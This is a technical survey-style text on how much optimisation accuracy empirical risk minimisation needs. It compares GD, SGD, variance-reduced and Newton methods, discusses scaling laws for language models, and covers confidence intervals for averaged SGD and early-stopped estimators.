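- ν measures how noisy single-example gradients are relative to the curvature. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of F_n at ŵ, and let G be the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over the training examples at the same point. Then ν is an upper bound on the trace of GH⁻¹. For half the squared loss with noise variance 1, it is about d.

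The comparison covers GD, SGD and a second-order version of each, 2GD and 2SGD, which multiply every gradient by H⁻¹. This makes progress equally fast in steep and flat directions. The time to reach a target excess risk ε then follows in three steps:

1. Set ρ equal to the estimation error. A larger ρ would dominate the excess risk, and a smaller one would take time without changing its order.
2. Both terms must be of order ε, so ρ is about ε and n is about d ε^(−1/α) log(1/ε).
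3. Multiply the cost of one step by the number of steps needed to reach ρ, and substitute these values.

The last two columns of the table use d = ν = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and α = 1, with all constants set to 1.

| Method | Cost of a step | Steps to reach ρ | Time to reach ε | κ = 10 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | nd | κ log(1/ρ) | d²κ ε^(−1/α) log²(1/ε) | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| SGD | d | νκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ε | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ |
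| 2GD | d² + nd | log log(1/ρ) | d² ε^(−1/α) log(1/ε) log log(1/ε) | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2SGD | d² | ν/ρ | d²ν/ε | 10¹² | 10¹² |

SGD is about five times faster than GD for κ = 10 but takes about twice as long for κ = 100. The sample has 6.9 million examples in both cases. With κ = 10, GD makes 69 passes over the sample and SGD makes 14. With κ = 100, GD makes 691 passes and SGD about 1,450, because SGD's time grows with κ² and GD's with κ.

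With α = 1, SGD is faster whenever νκ is below d log²(1/ε), which here means κ below 48. SGD eventually becomes faster for any κ as ε shrinks, but the threshold on κ grows only as log²(1/ε), so for κ = 100 the target ε has to be below 0.000045. Bottou and Bousquet's often-repeated conclusion that the worst optimisers are the best learners concerns the limit of small ε, and they note that d, κ and ν matter a great deal in practice.

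The case for SGD is much stronger when α = ½. GD then takes a thousand times longer, since it needs 6.9 billion examples, while the formula for SGD doesn't involve α. With κ = 10, SGD reaches the target after 10⁸ steps, having seen at most 1.5% of that sample. This comparison may be unfair to GD, because SGD's convergence rate relies on curvature around ŵ, while the sample size for GD doesn't take that curvature into account. If the curvature is good enough for SGD's rate, GD may need far fewer than 6.9 billion examples.

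2GD has the smallest numbers in the table, but the formula assumes that H⁻¹ is already available. For a linear model, computing H from the sample takes about nd² = 6.9 × 10¹² operations, about 500 times the total in the table.

### Timings on a text collection

In the 2010 talk *Large Scale Machine Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Bottou tested the argument on RCV1, a collection of Reuters news stories. He trained a linear classifier with 47,152 features to recognise stories in one category, using 781,265 examples for training and 23,149 for testing. The first three rows use the hinge loss and the others the logistic loss, all with a ridge penalty.

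| Solver | Training time | Training objective | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVMLight | 23,642 s | 0.2275 | 6.02% |
| SVMPerf | 66 s | 0.2278 | 6.03% |
| SGD | 1.4 s | 0.2275 | 6.02% |
| TRON, tolerance 0.01 | 30 s | 0.18907 | 5.68% |
| TRON, tolerance 0.001 | 44 s | 0.18890 | 5.70% |
| SGD | 2.3 s | 0.18893 | 5.66% |

SGD was nearly 17,000 times faster than SVMLight, a solver that works on the dual form of the SVM problem, and it misclassified the same share of test stories. With TRON, a Newton-type solver, the stricter tolerance took 14 more seconds and gave a slightly higher test error. These differences in error are too small to mean much, because an error rate near 6% on a test set of this size has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points. A difference of 0.02 points is about five stories.

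The speed ratio is due as much to SVMLight being slow as to SGD being fast. Bottou's later software page, *Stochastic Gradient Descent (v.2)*, adds a newer dual solver that reaches 6.02% test error in 2.5 seconds on the same task, against less than a second for SGD. The page also gives an example, dividing sentences into phrases with a 1.7-million-parameter model, in which a noticeably higher training objective did not hurt test performance. The batch solver L-BFGS reduced the training objective to 9,042 in about 3,000 seconds and scored 93.74% on the test set. Averaged SGD stopped at 9,204 after 134 seconds and scored 93.79%.

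### More data, less training time

In *SVM Optimization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008) argued that extra data should never increase the time needed to reach a given error, and asked whether it can reduce that time. If a thousand examples are enough to reach 5% error in an hour, then given ten thousand, we could ignore nine thousand and still finish in an hour. Most analyses of solvers instead treat extra data as a burden, because a larger sample makes a larger optimisation problem.

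Their analysis starts from a reference predictor v with small norm. Let F be the expected hinge loss without the penalty, and let ρ be the shortfall in the penalised training loss. With any fixed confidence,

F(w̃) ≤ F(v) + 2ρ + (λ/2)‖v‖² + O(1/(λn)).

The third term is the error introduced by the penalty, and the last is the statistical error. The term 2ρ comes from the linear-score theorem of Sridharan and colleagues.

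Now take PEGASOS, a version of SGD for SVMs. After T steps its shortfall is of order 1/(λT), up to logarithms, whatever the sample size. Substituting this for ρ and choosing the best λ gives an excess loss over v of order ‖v‖/√T + ‖v‖/√n. Setting this equal to ε and solving for T,

T ≈ 1/(ε/‖v‖ − 1/√n)².

With ε = 0.01, ‖v‖ = 1 and constants set to 1, at least 10,000 examples are needed, and the required time is infinite with exactly 10,000.

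| Examples n | Steps T | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| 12,100 | 1,210,000 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 360,000 | 25 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,346 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | – |

Near the statistical limit, estimation error takes up almost the whole target, so ρ must be tiny. More examples allow a larger ρ. Going from 12,100 examples to 14,400 cuts the time by a factor of 3.4, but going beyond 40,000 can cut it by at most another factor of 4.

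The linear dependence on ρ matters because, with the cubic tolerance for ridge-penalised Lipschitz losses, PEGASOS would need about 1/ε⁴ steps, or 10⁸ in this example, even with unlimited data.

Other solvers benefit less from more data because each of their steps becomes slower as the sample grows. SVMPerf goes through the whole sample at every step, so its time is proportional to n/(ε/‖v‖ − 1/√n)². This time is shortest at four times the minimum sample size and increases for larger samples. For a dual method whose time grows like n², the best sample size is barely above the minimum.

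The experiments used the same Reuters category and a dataset on forest cover. On both, PEGASOS reached a fixed test error in fewer steps as the training set grew. Close to the smallest workable sample, 10–20% more data cut the running time by about a factor of five, and on the forest data four times as many examples cut it by a factor of ten. SVMLight slowed down as the training set grew, taking 1,371 seconds to reach 5.25% error on the Reuters task with 330,000 examples and 4.4 hours with 700,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro chose λ using test results, which they call slightly cheating, so someone who also has to search for λ would need more time.

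They also describe a case in which extra data would not save time. If one pass is enough to come very close to the exact minimiser, the time needed stays constant once the sample exceeds the statistical limit. In 2008 they knew of no efficient one-pass solver for SVMs.

### Variance-reduced solvers

SGD slows down near the minimum because the gradients on single examples don't vanish there, even though their average does. The step size has to shrink to average out this noise, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps.

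Stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG), which Johnson and Zhang introduced in 2013, removes most of the noise. Every so often it stores the current parameter u and computes the full gradient ∇F_n(u). In between, it draws one example z at a time and steps along

∇ℓ(w; z) − ∇ℓ(u; z) + ∇F_n(u).

This equals ∇F_n(w) on average over z, as in SGD. But when w and u are both close to ŵ, the first two gradients almost cancel for every z, so the noise disappears as the run converges. The step size can therefore stay constant, and the shortfall shrinks by a constant factor per round, as with GD.

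*Un-regularizing* (Frostig, Ge and colleagues, 2015) compares the running times of such solvers. Ignoring further logarithms, the number of single-example gradients a solver needs is log(1/ρ) times the factor in the table. The condition number κ now uses the smoothness of the individual losses, so it can be larger than the condition number for GD.

| Method | Factor | n = 10,000, κ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
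| GD | nκ | 10,000,000,000 |
| Accelerated GD | n√κ | 10,000,000 |
| SVRG | n + κ | 1,010,000 |
| Accelerated SVRG | n + √(nκ) | 110,000 |

The paper introduces the accelerated version, which roughly solves each of a sequence of problems with a strong added penalty and moves the centre of the penalty between them.

In Bottou and Bousquet's setting with 6.9 million examples, κ is negligible next to n, so SVRG takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁰ operations whether κ is 10 or 100. SGD takes twice as long as SVRG when κ = 10 and 200 times as long when κ = 100. The reversal between GD and SGD therefore matters much less once SVRG is available.

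Variance reduction also makes the choice of ρ less critical. Reducing ρ from 0.001 to 0.00001 multiplies SGD's time by 100 but SVRG's by only 1.7. With SVRG, someone unsure whether a problem has a linear or a square-root transfer can therefore use the stricter tolerance.

### Samples that grow during the run

Even SVRG takes about log n passes over the data to reach a tolerance of order 1/n, and most of them are wasteful. The first passes process millions of examples when the parameter estimate is still so poor that a few thousand would be enough to improve it.

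One way to avoid the factor log n is to start with a small subset of the data, minimise the empirical risk on it to roughly its own estimation error, then double the subset and continue from the same parameter. If the estimation error is of order 1/n, doubling n halves the target error, so each stage has to reduce the error by only a constant factor, which takes a constant number of passes. The subset sizes n, n/2, n/4 and so on add up to at most 2n, so the total time is proportional to n.

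Frostig, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass*, point out two difficulties with this doubling trick. The last stages must hold a constant fraction of the dataset in memory. A proof would also have to show that the curvature of F_n resembles that of F, and that a solution this rough on the subset still predicts well. They conjecture that such a proof exists but use a different method that avoids the training loss.

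### Matching the exact minimiser in one pass

For strongly convex losses, the single-pass bounds from online-to-batch conversion have the right power of n up to a logarithmic factor, but their constants can make them far larger than the exact minimiser's true error. They therefore don't show whether one pass can match the exact ERM on every problem, including the constants.

For smooth losses with w* in the interior, the expected excess risk of the exact ERM approaches ν/(2n) as n grows, where ν is the trace of GH⁻¹ and both matrices are computed for F at w*. Mean estimation with variance 1 has ν = 1, which gives 1/(2n). In least squares with noise variance τ², the excess risk approaches dτ²/n when measured in full squared error.

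In his talk, Bottou explains why one pass might achieve this. Adding one more example z to a sample of n moves the exact minimiser by approximately

−(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ŵ; z).

2SGD takes this step at time n, so if it starts close enough to the minimiser, it follows ŵ as the sample grows. It processes each example only once. In mean estimation, H = 1 and the match is exact.

Storing and multiplying by a d × d matrix is rarely feasible. In 1992 Polyak and Juditsky showed that plain SGD has the same limit if its step size decreases slowly, for example like t^(−0.75), and it returns the average of its iterates. But the theorem describes only the limit, and Bottou warns that a run may need more than one pass to reach the asymptotic regime. On a dataset with 500 features and 250,000 training examples, averaged SGD reached 21.86% test error in 4 seconds, while plain SGD reached 21.95% in 51 seconds.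 The averaged SGD implementation ran plain SGD for the first pass before it began averaging.

Frostig and colleagues gave a guarantee for finite n. Their method, Streaming SVRG, replaces the full gradient in SVRG by an average over fresh examples:

1. At the current parameter u, average the gradients on k new examples.
2. Take a random number of SVRG steps, up to a fixed maximum, with a new example for each step and this average in place of ∇F_n(u).
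3. Multiply k by a constant b and repeat from the new parameter.

The second step moves towards the point where ∇F(w) equals ∇F(u) minus its estimate. This difference is the negative of the sampling error in the k gradients. Near w*, the point's distance from w* is H⁻¹ times this error, and the error of the exact ERM on k examples has the same expression to first order. Each stage is therefore about as good as ERM on its own batch. Because the batches grow, the last one contains roughly (b − 1)/b of all the examples used so far.

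For least squares with bounded inputs and a λ-strongly convex F, the expected excess risk after n examples is at most

[(1 + 4/b) √(ν/(2n)) + √(E₀ (κ/n)^p)]²,

where E₀ is the excess risk at the start and p ≥ 2 is another parameter of the method. The first term approaches the ERM rate as b grows, and the effect of a bad start vanishes faster than the statistical error. For other losses, such as logistic regression, the ratio to ERM also tends to 1 if the curvature doesn't change too abruptly from point to point.

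The theorem requires n ≥ b^(p² + 6p) κ. With the smallest allowed values, b = 3 and p = 2, n must be at least 43 million times κ, and the leading term is still 5.4 times the ERM rate. Bringing that term within 10% of the ERM rate requires b = 82 and more than 10³⁰κ examples. Frostig and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants, so the result is best read as a proof that one pass can in principle match exact minimisation on such problems.

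### Parameters, tokens and steps in language models

Training a large language model is usually a large-scale problem in Bottou and Bousquet's sense, because developers usually fix the computing budget first. Scaling laws, which are power laws fitted to many training runs, describe how the loss depends on the budget. Here d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words).

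*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave an early law with one term for model size and one for the number of optimisation steps. The law assumed unlimited data, so it included approximation and optimisation errors but no estimation error.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, divided the loss differently. Training normally went over the data once, so they observed that nobody ever obtains ŵ. They therefore put estimation and optimisation error into a single term that depends on n, and fitted

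loss = 1.69 + 406.4/d^0.34 + 410.7/n^0.28

to more than 400 models. The constant is an estimate of the unpredictability of text itself. They had expected the last exponent to be ½ at best, the rate for a single pass of SGD, and the fitted value is much lower.

Training takes about 6dn arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget a larger model size d means fewer training tokens n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the best split gives more of any extra computation to the resource whose error falls more slowly. Here that resource is data, and in the fit the best n grows as the 0.54th power of the budget and the best d as the 0.46th. Two other methods in the same paper gave exponents of about ½ for both.

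The formula explains why Hoffmann and colleagues thought earlier models were too large. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their own model, Chinchilla, used a similar amount of computation but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameter term | Token term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
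| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. But we cannot use a scaling law with one data term to decide how long to train once we have used all the available tokens. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the data variable in a fitted curve may stand for unique examples, processed tokens or passes. These are equivalent up to a constant only when each example is used once.

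### Scaling laws with a separate term for optimisation

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, proved a law in which model size, sample size and steps all appear. The inputs have infinitely many features, with curvature k^(−a) in the k-th direction, and that direction contributes k^(−b) to the variance of the target, with a and b above 1. A model with d parameters sees only d random combinations of the features. After T steps with initial step size η, and ignoring logarithms, GD has excess risk of order

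d^(1−b) + (ηT)^((1−b)/a) + min{d, (ηT)^(1/a)}/n.

The terms are the approximation error, the bias and the variance. The number of directions fitted so far is roughly (ηT)^(1/a). SGD that draws examples at random from the sample also has a fluctuation error, which doesn't change the order when a ≥ b and T is at most n^(a/b).

For a = 2, b = 1.5, n = 10,000, a large d and constants set to 1:

| Passes | Steps T | Bias | Variance | Sum |
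|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.089 |
| 22 | 215,000 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |

Up to about n^(a/b − 1) passes, 22 in this case, the bias dominates and does not depend on n, so a step on a repeated example is as useful as a step on a new one, up to a constant. Stopping after that many passes gives excess risk of order n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/4) for one pass. Simulations with these values of a and b produced exponents close to both. If b is between a and a + 1, one pass already achieves the best rate. This is the same boundary as in kernel regression, where one pass was too short for hard targets.

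With a computing budget C = Td, the best choice is d of order C^(1/(a+1)) and T of order C^(a/(a+1)). The solver then fits about as many directions as the model has. For C = 10¹², this gives 10⁴ parameters, 10⁸ steps and an excess risk of about 0.01. A single pass would require 10⁸ examples, but repeated passes achieve the same risk with 10⁶ examples and the same amount of computation.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of repetition more exactly, using the effective reuse rate, which is the factor by which a dataset would have to grow for one pass to match K passes over the original. An earlier empirical formula by Muennighoff and colleagues gives a rate of 3.7 for four passes and at most 16.4 for any number of passes, regardless of the dataset's size.

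Yan and colleagues prove that the limit depends on n. In strongly convex linear regression with a constant step size tuned for each run, the reuse rate is close to K as long as K is well below log n. For K far above log n it levels off at

(average curvature / smallest curvature) × ¼ log n.

If the ratio of curvatures is 10, this limit is about 35 for a million examples and 52 for a billion. When the curvatures and the data follow power laws, the limit can instead grow like a power of n. Part of the effect comes from the constant step size, which puts a single pass at a disadvantage. With a suitable decreasing step size, one pass is within a factor of order κ of the best possible risk, so the reuse rate cannot exceed order κ however large n is.

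According to the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), no proof of this kind covers the transformer, the architecture behind language models. The review lists as an open problem how best to divide a fixed number of steps between new and repeated examples. Yan and colleagues therefore also trained language models, on up to 200 billion repeated tokens. Repeated data were nearly as good as new data for the first few passes, and the number of passes at which the benefit levelled off grew in proportion to log n.

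The budget also limits the choice of batch size, the number of examples whose gradients go into each step. In *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression*, Chen, Zhou and Zhou (2026) extend the law to batch sizes that change during training. For a given number and size of steps, batch size affects only the noise, not the bias. But in a single pass over n examples, larger batches mean fewer steps, which increases the bias.

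For a fixed number of steps and a fixed total number of examples, each step's best batch size is proportional to the square root of its influence, meaning how much of its noise survives to the end of the run. Later steps correct most of the noise from early ones, so early batches can be small. With a = 2 and a constant step size, a step with one-sixteenth as many steps left as another should use a batch about eight times as large. Calculating the schedule exactly requires the curvatures of the population risk, which a practitioner would have to estimate.

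## Parameter estimates and confidence intervals

For prediction, a solver can usually stop once ρ is about as small as the statistical excess risk. A confidence interval for a parameter requires a much smaller ρ. Near the training minimum, an optimisation error of ρ can produce an error of order √ρ in the parameter. The interval remains valid only if this parameter error is small compared with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples and is usually of order 1/√n.

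### Two tolerances for M-estimators

An M-estimator is any estimate that minimises an average over the sample, so every ERM is one. Classical theory gives two tolerances for M-estimators. Both assume that d stays fixed as n grows, that F has curvature around w*, and that w̃ is already close to w*.

1. If ŵ approaches w* at rate r_n, a shortfall of order r_n² preserves that rate.
2. If √n(ŵ − w*) has a limiting normal distribution, a shortfall of smaller order than 1/n preserves that distribution. In other words, nρ must tend to zero.

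The basic inequality shows how large ρ can be without slowing the convergence rate. Let D be the distance from w̃ to w*. Curvature makes the excess risk at least a constant times D², and the fluctuation is usually of order D/√n. So D² is at most of order ρ + D/√n, and D is at most of order √ρ + 1/√n. If ρ is of order 1/n, the rate is still 1/√n. Some M-estimators converge at a slower rate r_n, so ρ can be larger, of order r_n². For example, the centre of the fixed-length interval that contains the most observations has r_n = n^(−1/3). For n = 10,000, r_n² is about 0.002, compared with 0.0001 at the usual rate.

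The tolerance for the normal distribution comes from local curvature. Write b = w̃ − ŵ for the solver's error. If F_n has curvature at least λ near ŵ, the length of b is at most √(2ρ/λ), as for any strongly convex loss. Now split the scaled error of w̃:

√n(w̃ − w*) = √n(ŵ − w*) + √n b.

The last term has length at most √(2nρ/λ). If nρ tends to zero, this term vanishes and the limiting distribution is the same as for ŵ. If ρ = c/n, its length can stay at √(2c/λ) however large the sample is.

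### A tenth of a standard error

Take mean estimation with n = 10,000, variance 1 and the half squared loss, which has curvature 1. The standard error is 0.01. Keeping the solver's error to a tenth of that, 0.001, requires

ρ = ½ × 0.001² = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The expected excess risk of the exact solution is ½ × 0.01² = 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the tolerance is a hundredth of the statistical excess risk.

Solver errors don't necessarily average out over samples. For example, if gradient descent with step size η = ½ always starts well below the sample mean, it always stops below the mean. The table assumes a constant error in one direction and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of w̃.

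| ρ | Solver's error, in standard errors | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 0.00005 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.1 | 94.9% | 0.0000505 |
| 0.0000125 | 0.5 | 92.1% | 0.0000625 |
| 0.00005 | 1 | 83.0% | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 1.41 | 70.7% | 0.00015 |

The common default ρ = 1/n, in the last row, triples the expected excess risk but leaves its order unchanged. It is a serious problem for the interval, whose coverage falls to 71% at every n. Only four more steps of gradient descent are needed to fix this here, by bringing ρ below 5 × 10⁻⁷.

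In least squares, the same ρ works for flat and steep directions, because the bound on the solver's error and the standard error grow at the same rate as curvature falls. With noise variance 1, a direction of curvature σ has standard error 1/√(nσ), and a shortfall ρ allows a solver error of up to the value √(2ρ/σ). The ratio of this bound to the standard error is √(2nρ) at any curvature, so ρ = 0.005/n keeps the solver's error within a tenth of a standard error in every direction.

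Gradient descent takes more steps to estimate coefficients in flat directions. In the earlier regression with n = 100 and curvatures 1 and 0.01, the estimate after one step predicted better than the exact solution. But the flat coefficient has standard error 1, and if its exact estimate is about 1, gradient descent needs about 230 steps to come within 0.1 of that estimate.

### One Newton step

A single correction can replace a long run. Start from a rough estimate w_0, compute the gradient of F_n and its matrix of second derivatives H_n there, and set

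w_1 = w_0 − H_n⁻¹ ∇F_n(w_0).

If F_n were quadratic, this Newton step would land exactly on ŵ. In general it misses only because the curvature changes between w_0 and ŵ. If H_n changes at rate at most M and the smallest curvature is λ, then

‖w_1 − ŵ‖ ≤ (M/(2λ)) ‖w_0 − ŵ‖².

Because the Newton step squares the error, one step is enough for inference if the starting point's distance from ŵ is of smaller order than n^(−1/4). With n = 10,000 and M = λ = 1, a starting point that is off by 0.04, or four standard errors, leaves an error of at most 0.0008 after the step. We could obtain such a starting point by fitting only 1,000 of the examples. With unit variance, its typical error is 0.032, and the Newton step on the full sample reduces this to about 0.0005.

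The rough estimate can also come from a different method. A standard example is estimating the centre of a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The likelihood can have several local maxima, so a solver may converge to the wrong one. The sample median is a safe starting point, with variance about 2.47/n. One Newton step from the median reduces the variance to about 2/n in large samples, which is the variance of the maximum likelihood estimator and the lowest any regular estimator can achieve.

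The Newton step is also useful for deciding when to stop another solver. The vector H_n⁻¹∇F_n(w̃), computed at w̃, approximates w̃ − ŵ, so one can compare each coordinate with the standard error of the corresponding parameter estimate before stopping.

### The limit theorem for averaged SGD

The average of a single SGD pass can match the exact minimiser's limiting excess risk, and it can also have the same limiting distribution. As before, H is the curvature matrix of F at w*, and G is the covariance of single-example gradients there. Avetisyan and colleagues state the theorem for step sizes c(t + t_0)^(−a), with a between ½ and 1. For a smooth F with an interior minimum, under conditions on stability and noise, the average w̄ of the iterates satisfies

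√n(w̄ − w*) → N(0, H⁻¹GH⁻¹) in distribution.

The limit is called the sandwich covariance. G describes the noise in the gradients, and multiplying by H⁻¹ on each side turns errors in the gradient into errors in the parameter. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, G equals H, and the covariance reduces to H⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information.

A confidence interval is computed after a finite number of steps, so we need to know how close the estimator's distribution is to normal at that point. *Normal Approximation for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Non-Asymptotic Rates of Martingale CLT* (2019) gave early explicit rates, and *Berry–Esseen Bounds for Multivariate Nonlinear Statistics* (2021) gave bounds for both M-estimators and averaged SGD. The usual measure now is the largest difference, over all convex sets, between the true probability and the normal approximation.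 This difference limits the coverage error of every convex confidence region.

For strongly convex, smooth problems, Avetisyan and colleagues report a bound of order

n^(−1/2) + n^(−(a−1/2)) + n^(−(1−a)).

The best exponent is a = ¾, which gives a bound on the coverage error of order n^(−1/4). For linear problems such as least squares, a = ⅔ gives n^(−1/3). With constants set to 1 and n = 10,000, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.046, so the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 95% interval is only about 85%, or 90% for linear problems.

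Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov proved in *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent* (November 2026) that the rate n^(−1/4) is the best possible for these step sizes. They give a smooth, strongly convex problem in one dimension with two sources of error. Its curvature differs on the two sides of w*, so symmetric noise pushes the average off centre. The variance also approaches its limit slowly, and with a = ¾ it is still about 2% too high after 10⁸ steps. For large n, the worst coverage error of one-sided intervals is at least about 0.27n^(−1/4), even if we know the limiting variance. This bound falls to 0.01 after about 550,000 steps.

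Using the limiting covariance causes some of the error. *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that for some step sizes, a covariance calculated for the actual number of steps is more accurate.

In practice we also have to estimate the variance, and the iterates alone contain little information about it. The sandwich covariance depends on the curvature H, which affects the gradients only in proportion to the distance from w*, so each new step carries less information about H as SGD converges. If an estimator uses only the iterates and step sizes, its worst-case relative error in the variance is at least of order n^(−(1−a)/2). Belomestny and colleagues conclude that bringing both this error and the normal-approximation error below ε takes at least order ε^(−6) steps, with the smallest exponent at a = ⅔. With a known variance, order ε^(−4)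 steps are enough on their example. For ε = 0.01 and constants set to 1, that is 10¹² steps with an estimated variance and 10⁸ with a known one.

They note that this isn't a lower bound on the coverage error of every interval, and it doesn't apply if the program can compute second derivatives from the data. *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* (2026) uses second derivatives to estimate the covariance for SGD with a constant step size. It averages the second-derivative matrices and the products of gradients along the run, and inserts both averages into the sandwich formula. The estimate converges to the right covariance if the step size tends to zero while the number of steps times the step size grows without limit.

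Other changes to SGD reduce its mean squared error. Avetisyan and colleagues describe ROOT-SGD, which averages gradients recursively and restarts. The expected squared distance between its estimate and w* is at most the trace of the sandwich covariance divided by n, plus a remainder of order n^(−3/2) up to logarithms. Richardson–Romberg extrapolation runs SGD with two constant step sizes, η and 2η. It returns twice the average from the η run minus the average from the 2η run, which cancels the leading bias.

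### Random draws from a fixed sample

The limit theorem assumes a new example at every step. If SGD draws examples at random from a fixed sample, with replacement, the distribution it sees is the sample itself, and the minimiser it approaches is ŵ. Applying the theorem to this distribution gives w̄ a covariance of about H⁻¹GH⁻¹/T around ŵ after T draws. The sampling error of ŵ adds H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, so the total is about

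H⁻¹GH⁻¹ (1/n + 1/T).

The extra term is easy to see in mean estimation. With step size 1/t, SGD averages the examples it draws, so n random draws with replacement give the mean of a bootstrap sample, in which some examples appear several times and others not at all.

| Random draws T | Variance relative to ŵ | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval that ignores resampling |
|---|---|---|
| n | 2 | 83.4% |
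| 10n | 1.1 | 93.8% |
| 100n | 1.01 | 94.9% |

At T = 100n draws, the standard deviation of the resampling error is a tenth of a standard error, the same target as in the mean-estimation example. A simpler solution is to widen the interval by a factor of √(1 + n/T), which is 1.41 for T = n. The extra noise can also be useful, because with T = n the spread of repeated runs on the same sample estimates the standard error of ŵ, as in the bootstrap.

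### Cross-validation before convergence

A run that is deliberately stopped early never meets these tolerances, but we may still want to estimate how well it predicts. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model n times, each time without one example, and averages the losses on the omitted examples. A common shortcut fits the model once and then takes one Newton step for each omitted example. This works well at the exact minimiser, but before convergence the Newton step also moves the parameter towards the minimum, so the result no longer approximates an early-stopped run without that example.

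Luo, Ren and Barber (2023), in *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation*, follow the n leave-one-out runs approximately while the main run proceeds. Write F^(−i) for the training loss without example i, and v_i for the approximate parameter of that run. Each step is

v_i ← v_i − η[∇F^(−i)(w_t) + ∇²F^(−i)(w_t)(v_i − w_t)].

The bracketed expression approximates the gradient at v_i using derivatives at w_t, the parameter of the main run. All n approximations therefore use derivatives at the same point, which avoids most of the computation when n is much larger than d.

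The theory assumes that the curvature of every F^(−i) stays between positive constants throughout the run, that gradients are bounded, and that the curvature doesn't change too fast. Then, at every step of gradient descent, the exact leave-one-out parameters are within order 1/n of w_t, and the approximations are within order 1/n² of the exact parameters. For SGD with batches of size K, the error is of order 1/(nK). If gradient descent converges, the method gives the same answer as the Newton shortcut.

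In simulations of logistic regression with 20 features, the final approximation error fell from 0.0015 at n = 250 to 0.000068 at n = 1,000. At n = 1,000 the method was six to seven times faster than exact leave-one-out. In the early iterations, the Newton shortcut was less accurate than using w_t for every omitted example.

### Correcting an unconverged estimate

Confidence intervals from an early-stopped run require a correction for its bias. Bellec and Tan (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*, derive such a correction for linear regression with d comparable to n, where even ŵ may be far from w*. They assume Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, Gaussian noise, and an algorithm that starts at zero and runs for a fixed number of iterations. Their results cover gradient descent, accelerated versions and methods for non-smooth penalties.

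The correction starts with the training residuals, the differences between labels and predictions. After one gradient step from zero, the prediction for example i includes a contribution from its own label, about (ηd/n)y_i for inputs with unit variance. This makes the training residual too small, and adding (ηd/n)y_i back gives a residual like that on a new example. At later steps, the correction is a weighted sum of all earlier residuals, with weights calculated from the data and the derivatives of the solver's updates. The average squared corrected residual estimates the test error r_t, with an error of order 1/√n.

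The same weights c_{t,s} correct each coefficient. Let e_s be the list of residuals at iterate s, X the matrix of inputs, and u_j the j-th column of Σ⁻¹. The corrected estimate is

w_{t,j} + (1/n) Σ_s c_{t,s} e_s·(X u_j),

where the sum runs over the iterates up to t. For nearly all coefficients, it is approximately normal around the true value, with variance r_t(Σ⁻¹)_{jj}/n. Even the starting point w = 0 gives a valid interval, though a wide one. The correction then equals the average of y_i(x_i·u_j), whose mean is exactly w*_j.

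Bellec and Tan ran gradient descent on 1,200 simulated examples with 1,500 features. The test error was lowest after seven steps and then rose quickly. The estimated test error followed the true one closely, and the corrected first coefficient had a nearly normal distribution. Because interval length is proportional to √r_t, the iterate with the lowest test error also gives the shortest intervals. The main practical obstacle is that the intervals require Σ⁻¹, which we have to know or estimate, for example from unlabelled inputs. The test-error estimate doesn't require it.

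In *Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization*, Han and Xu (2024) extend the approach to other losses, including non-convex ones, and to non-Gaussian inputs. They assume independent features with light tails, which is a different restriction from a known Σ. Their corrected iterate is approximately normal around a multiple of w*. This multiple is 1 in linear regression, but in other models we have to estimate it, which may require knowing the overall signal strength.

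In experiments on linear regression, logistic regression and models with a non-linear link, with 1,200 examples, 1,000 features and 1,000 repetitions, the nominal 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage at each of 50 iterations. For logistic regression and the non-linear links, the intervals used the true signal strength. Fitting the logistic data with squared loss gave intervals of similar length to those from logistic loss and was about 50 times faster by the fiftieth iteration. With logistic loss, the intervals were shortest some time after the test error reached its minimum, so the best stopping time depends on whether the goal is prediction or inference.

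### Intervals for the population run

Another approach is to build the interval for the value the solver would reach on the population risk after the same number of steps, rather than for the true coefficient. In the regression with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the true flat coefficient is 0.1, and one gradient step on the population risk gives 0.001. One step on a sample of 100 gives a random value with mean 0.001 and standard deviation 0.01. An interval of ±0.02 around that value covers 0.001 about 95% of the time but almost never covers 0.1.

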